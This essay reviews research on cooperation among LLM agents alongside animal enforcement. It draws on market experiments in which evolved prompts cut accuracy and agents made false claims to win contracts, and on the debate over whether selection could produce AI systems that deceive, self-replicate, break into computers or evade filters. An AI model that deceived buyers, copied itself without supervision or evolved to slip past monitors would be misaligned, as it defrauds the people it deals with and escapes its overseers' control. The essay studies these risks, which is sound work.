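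In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their partners. After each encounter, agents updated their opinion of the other, could gossip about it, and decided whether to stay connected. In three kinds of game, cooperation lasted with this system but collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those that exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation. Zhu and colleagues object that some of the agents were altruistic from the start, which makes this weaker evidence about purely self-interested agents. Unlike people, the agents also preferred to pass on praise, so a market that relied on them for warnings might get too few.

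Freedom to leave can also help a cheat escape its bad record. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between agents' scores on different blockchains, so a bad record on one may not follow an agent to another. A record that moved with the agent would solve this, and would also let an honest seller leave a bad platform without becoming a newcomer again. But it would link everything the agent's principal does across markets, which is why Friedman and Resnick limited each anonymous identifier to one market.

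### What agents can do that animals cannot

An arriving client fish usually sees only the last few seconds of a cleaner's interaction with its previous client. A buyer's agent could search a seller's last 10,000 transactions if a platform had logged them all. But in *CoopEval*, reputation worked better with a shorter record, so a market may need to summarise its logs before agents can use them well.

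Agents can also warn one another, which client fish cannot do. One agent's warning could reach 50,000 buyers within seconds. A false warning would spread just as fast and could ruin an honest seller before anyone checked it.

The largest advantage AI agents have over animals may be that they can make commitments that others can verify. Software can publish its rules or lock up money in advance, while a cleaner fish cannot promise its client anything. In *CoopEval*, for example, each mediator publishes its complete plan, such as "cooperate if both players let me decide, and otherwise defect", and the agents then choose whether to let it play for them.

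Contracts go further by changing the payoffs. In the benchmark's simplest game, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects transfers 2 to the other player. A lone defector then ends up with 1 and its partner with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Neither needs to know anything about the other's past, so a player can trust a newcomer immediately.

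Such a contract requires somebody to establish what each side did and to enforce payment. The game's software did both, and a real market could do the same for contracts about delivery dates or payments. An enforceable contract for honest advice would be much harder to write, because the buyer may never find out whether the advice was honest.

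## Natural selection compared with the selection of AI systems

Worker bees eat other workers' eggs, and client fish chase cleaners that cheat, because ancestors that behaved this way left more descendants. Selection also favoured cheats that avoided getting caught or stopped cheating when it no longer benefited them. AI agents have no such ancestry, but training, developers' and users' choices, and the copying of successful agents also make some kinds of agent more common than others. These processes may or may not favour agents that keep to norms.

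### What surviving species leave out

Biologists can study only the cooperative species that still exist. Suppose that 100 lineages begin to cooperate and that enforcement evolves in 20 of them. Cooperation lasts in 18 of those 20, but in only two of the other 80. A biologist who studied the 20 lineages that still cooperate would find enforcement in 90% of them, although it evolved in only 20% of the original lineages. The animal record is therefore good evidence that enforcement can protect cooperation, but poor evidence of how often enforcement evolves.

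Successful enforcement is easy to overlook, which creates another bias in the opposite direction. Plants inherit mitochondria through the seed, not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene loses nothing by stopping a plant from making pollen. Ågren and colleagues report that biologists rarely see this sterility in wild populations of the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*. It appears when they cross the plant with a related species, because the cross separates the selfish mitochondrial genes from the nuclear genes that suppress them.

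Models avoid both biases, since a modeller can start before enforcement exists and see every failure. Ågren and colleagues built six, for systems ranging from early replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. One concerns early cells that carried bacteria, such as the ancestors of mitochondria. When two cells fuse, bacteria that kill the other cell's bacteria double their share of the offspring. If the killing reduces the offspring's fitness by a fraction c, killers spread when

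2(1 − c) > 1

which means that c must be less than one half. When two killers meet, they destroy each other and the cell hardly reproduces. Even so, killers keep spreading as long as any peaceful bacteria remain. The cells can end the contest by evolving a rule that only one parent passes on its bacteria. A lineage that never evolved such a remedy might have left nothing to study.

In all six models, selfishness evolved when enforcement was unavailable, and enforcement could evolve over a wide range of costs. But the models assume that mutations for enforcement occur, and they do not estimate how often costs in nature are low enough for enforcement to evolve.

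### Fast suppression and a failure

Fruit flies show how quickly enforcement can evolve. The P element is a piece of DNA that copies itself within the fly's genome and can make offspring sterile. Biologists first detected it in *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, and American populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years, or about 400 generations at ten a year. The element has since entered a second species, *D. simulans*, and several strains already seem able to silence it. Flies that silence the element benefit directly because they avoid the damage to their offspring.

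Enforcement is less likely to evolve against cheating that does little harm. Engineers want to use selfish genes to spread useful traits, such as resistance to malaria in mosquitoes, but worry that the mosquitoes will evolve ways to suppress the genes. According to Ågren and colleagues, these genes have the best chance of lasting if they harm the mosquito less than suppressing them would. Minor cheating by AI agents might persist for the same reason.

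Tasmanian devils, by contrast, lacked effective enforcement against a facial cancer that spreads between them as living tumour cells and threatens the species. Immune systems normally reject cells from another animal, but devils vary so little in the genes used for this recognition that the tumour escapes rejection. The devils now seem to be evolving resistance. As their case illustrates, a cheat that gets past one enforcer can get past the rest if they are all alike. A market policed entirely by copies of one model would have this weakness.

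### Evolution in a simulated market

Selection requires only that individuals differ, that copies resemble their originals, and that some individuals get copied more than others. Companies can unintentionally create these conditions among AI agents when they try several sets of instructions, drop those that lose money and copy those that make money.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created the conditions deliberately in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each run, 20 agents answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, while the other had no fine but charged one unit for each token (a small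 piece of text) that the agent wrote.

Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite its prompt with some variation. In a neutral version without money, they removed two random agents per round and copied random members of the population. Each version had ten runs, with these average results:

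| | Fines for wrong answers | Charges per token | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts told them to answer without showing any working survived longer, so those prompts spread. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. The model calculates less accurately when it writes less, so accuracy fell sharply even though nothing in the market rewarded wrong answers.

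The neutral version tests whether rewriting alone changes the prompts in a particular direction. Accuracy rose in that version, though not significantly, so rewriting cannot explain the collapse, but it may explain part of the improvement in the market with fines. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control in their donor game, so some of the change they saw over ten generations may have come from how the models rewrote advice.

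The fines were an effective form of enforcement. An agent had to answer at least 80% of problems correctly to avoid losing money, and the population's accuracy rose well above that. No agent knew the payment rules, remembered earlier rounds or learned that it had paid a fine, so the fines worked by changing which prompts survived, as egg-eating changes which of the worker bees' genes survive. Fines could therefore make a population of agents better behaved even if they don't change an agent's behavior within a single game.

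The experiment is evidence about careless work, not about norms between agents. The inaccurate agents took full payment for work that was wrong nine times in ten, which resembles cheating, but they broke no rule and never dealt with one another. The experiment also used only one model and one task, and no version both fined agents for errors and charged them for tokens, as many real markets in effect do.

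### Two views of where selection leads

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote in *PNAS* in April 2026 that they expect the selection of AI systems to become dangerous. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

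They also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Breeding has made farm animals easier to control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help the systems deceive people and escape. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

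The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that today's AI systems are domesticated. In a 2025 paper quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they argue that natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers and customers can choose obedient and unaggressive systems, even in a fiercely competitive market. More capable systems also need not be more inclined to escape. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best humans without becoming any harder to control.

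The two sides agree in part. Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close that situation is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. Such systems can reproduce, but that alone does not mean selection has begun to shape them.

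Even selection without a breeder need not favour cheats. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. In each period, every program received 24 units of energy and met another program, and some evolved the ability to copy themselves over their partner. Copying took as few as 11 units. Programs could also steal energy, but a fifth of what they took was lost. If each theft takes 16 units, a meeting between two programs that copy themselves changes their energy as follows:

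| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains more energy by stealing whatever its partner does, yet stealing stayed rare in the populations that evolved. Stealing drained the energy that both programs needed to run, which slowed them down and often disrupted their copying. Programs that did not steal still harmed others, since they reproduced by overwriting them. But the result shows that cheating can stay rare without a breeder selecting against it, if it quickly harms the cheat too.

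### Who does the choosing

Müller and colleagues object that nobody controls selection centrally. A developer may favour docile models, but users and competitors can copy and modify openly published ones, and a platform may favour whatever holds attention or evades filters. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also shaped crops and dogs, each according to their own tastes. If a criminal breeds an agent for fraud, Boudry blames the criminal's intentions rather than blind evolution.

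For norms among agents, who bears the harm matters more than whether selection is blind. A guard dog can obey its owner perfectly and still bite the neighbours. Similarly, a company can choose an agent that follows every instruction, including instructions to mislead other companies' agents. Domestication makes agents serve whoever selects them, but it doesn't protect others unless harming them also hurts the selector.

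Suppose an agent that keeps to a market's norms earns $100 a week, one that breaks them earns $120, and operators copy agents each week in proportion to their earnings. The ratio of norm-breakers to norm-keepers then grows by a factor of 1.2 each week, so norm-breakers go from 1% of the market to about half in 25 weeks. If fines cost each norm-breaker an average of $30 a week, they earn only $90 and become rarer. Both outcomes can happen even if no operator cares whether its agents are honest.

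Copying of this kind also weakens Boudry's argument, in *What Does AI Want?*, that language models do not deceive in the biological sense. Boudry's reason is that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a model that a developer has released unchanged to everyone, but it is not true of a prompt that operators copy because it wins sales. In Pilgrim's market, selection changed what the agents did even though they wanted nothing.

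### What the chooser can see

Müller and colleagues argue that as AI systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. An agent that breaks a serious rule once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without a violation, but it would break the rule about 100 times in a million real tasks.

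Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about genes. Outward behaviour was an adequate guide because breeders lived with their animals and saw the traits they cared about. A buyer of AI services may see much less. The program checked every answer in Pilgrim's market with fines, where accuracy rose, but checked none in the other market.

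*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which the buyer could not check the agents' claims. Agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a client played by GPT-4o chose between them using only their public statements. The agents could then revise their own instructions in light of the result. When the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's success rate rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its instructions, and it also made more false claims.

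A single revision cannot establish the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace. Competition also did not create the dishonesty, since all six models made false claims in at least 84% of single-round contests before any revision, even when the instructions did not mention deception. The experiment does show what a buyer rewards when it pays for promises and never checks them against the work.

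### Whether enforcers can keep up

Ågren and colleagues model one cycle of a longer contest, in which new cheats may evolve to escape existing enforcement and better enforcement may follow. AI agents could go through such cycles much faster than flies. Pilgrim's populations changed within 25 rounds, and an AI system can also pass on what it has learned or redesign its successors without waiting for a beneficial mutation.

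A filter that misses a few dishonest agents can quickly stop working if operators copy the ones it missed. Suppose a platform removes 99% of 1,000 dishonest agents. Of the ten left, five were lucky and five have a prompt that always gets past the filter. If operators copy these ten until there are 1,000 again, about half will have that prompt. The filter will then catch only about half of the agents, and after operators copy the survivors again, it will catch almost none.

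Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner. Computer viruses have adapted to antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI systems could help to hunt down those that misbehave. The record with viruses is only partly reassuring, because nobody would cite it as a precedent if a catastrophe had ended the contest, so it is also subject to survivorship bias.

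Enforcers of norms among AI agents have an advantage over animals, because they can change what agents inherit. A bee that eats another bee's egg cannot remove the genes for laying from the bee that laid it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change every agent that uses the model by changing the model itself. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents record how prompts, memories and tools descend from one another, and sign each variant so that they can revoke it. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from obtaining computing power or deploying themselves without supervision.

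With such records, a platform that caught one of the five evasive agents could trace its relatives and remove them all, including those that had not yet cheated. It would still have to catch the first one, and it could not remove copies running on computers it does not control. For this reason, Müller and colleagues want humans to have complete control over how AI systems reproduce. This is hard to achieve once a developer has published a model for anyone to download.
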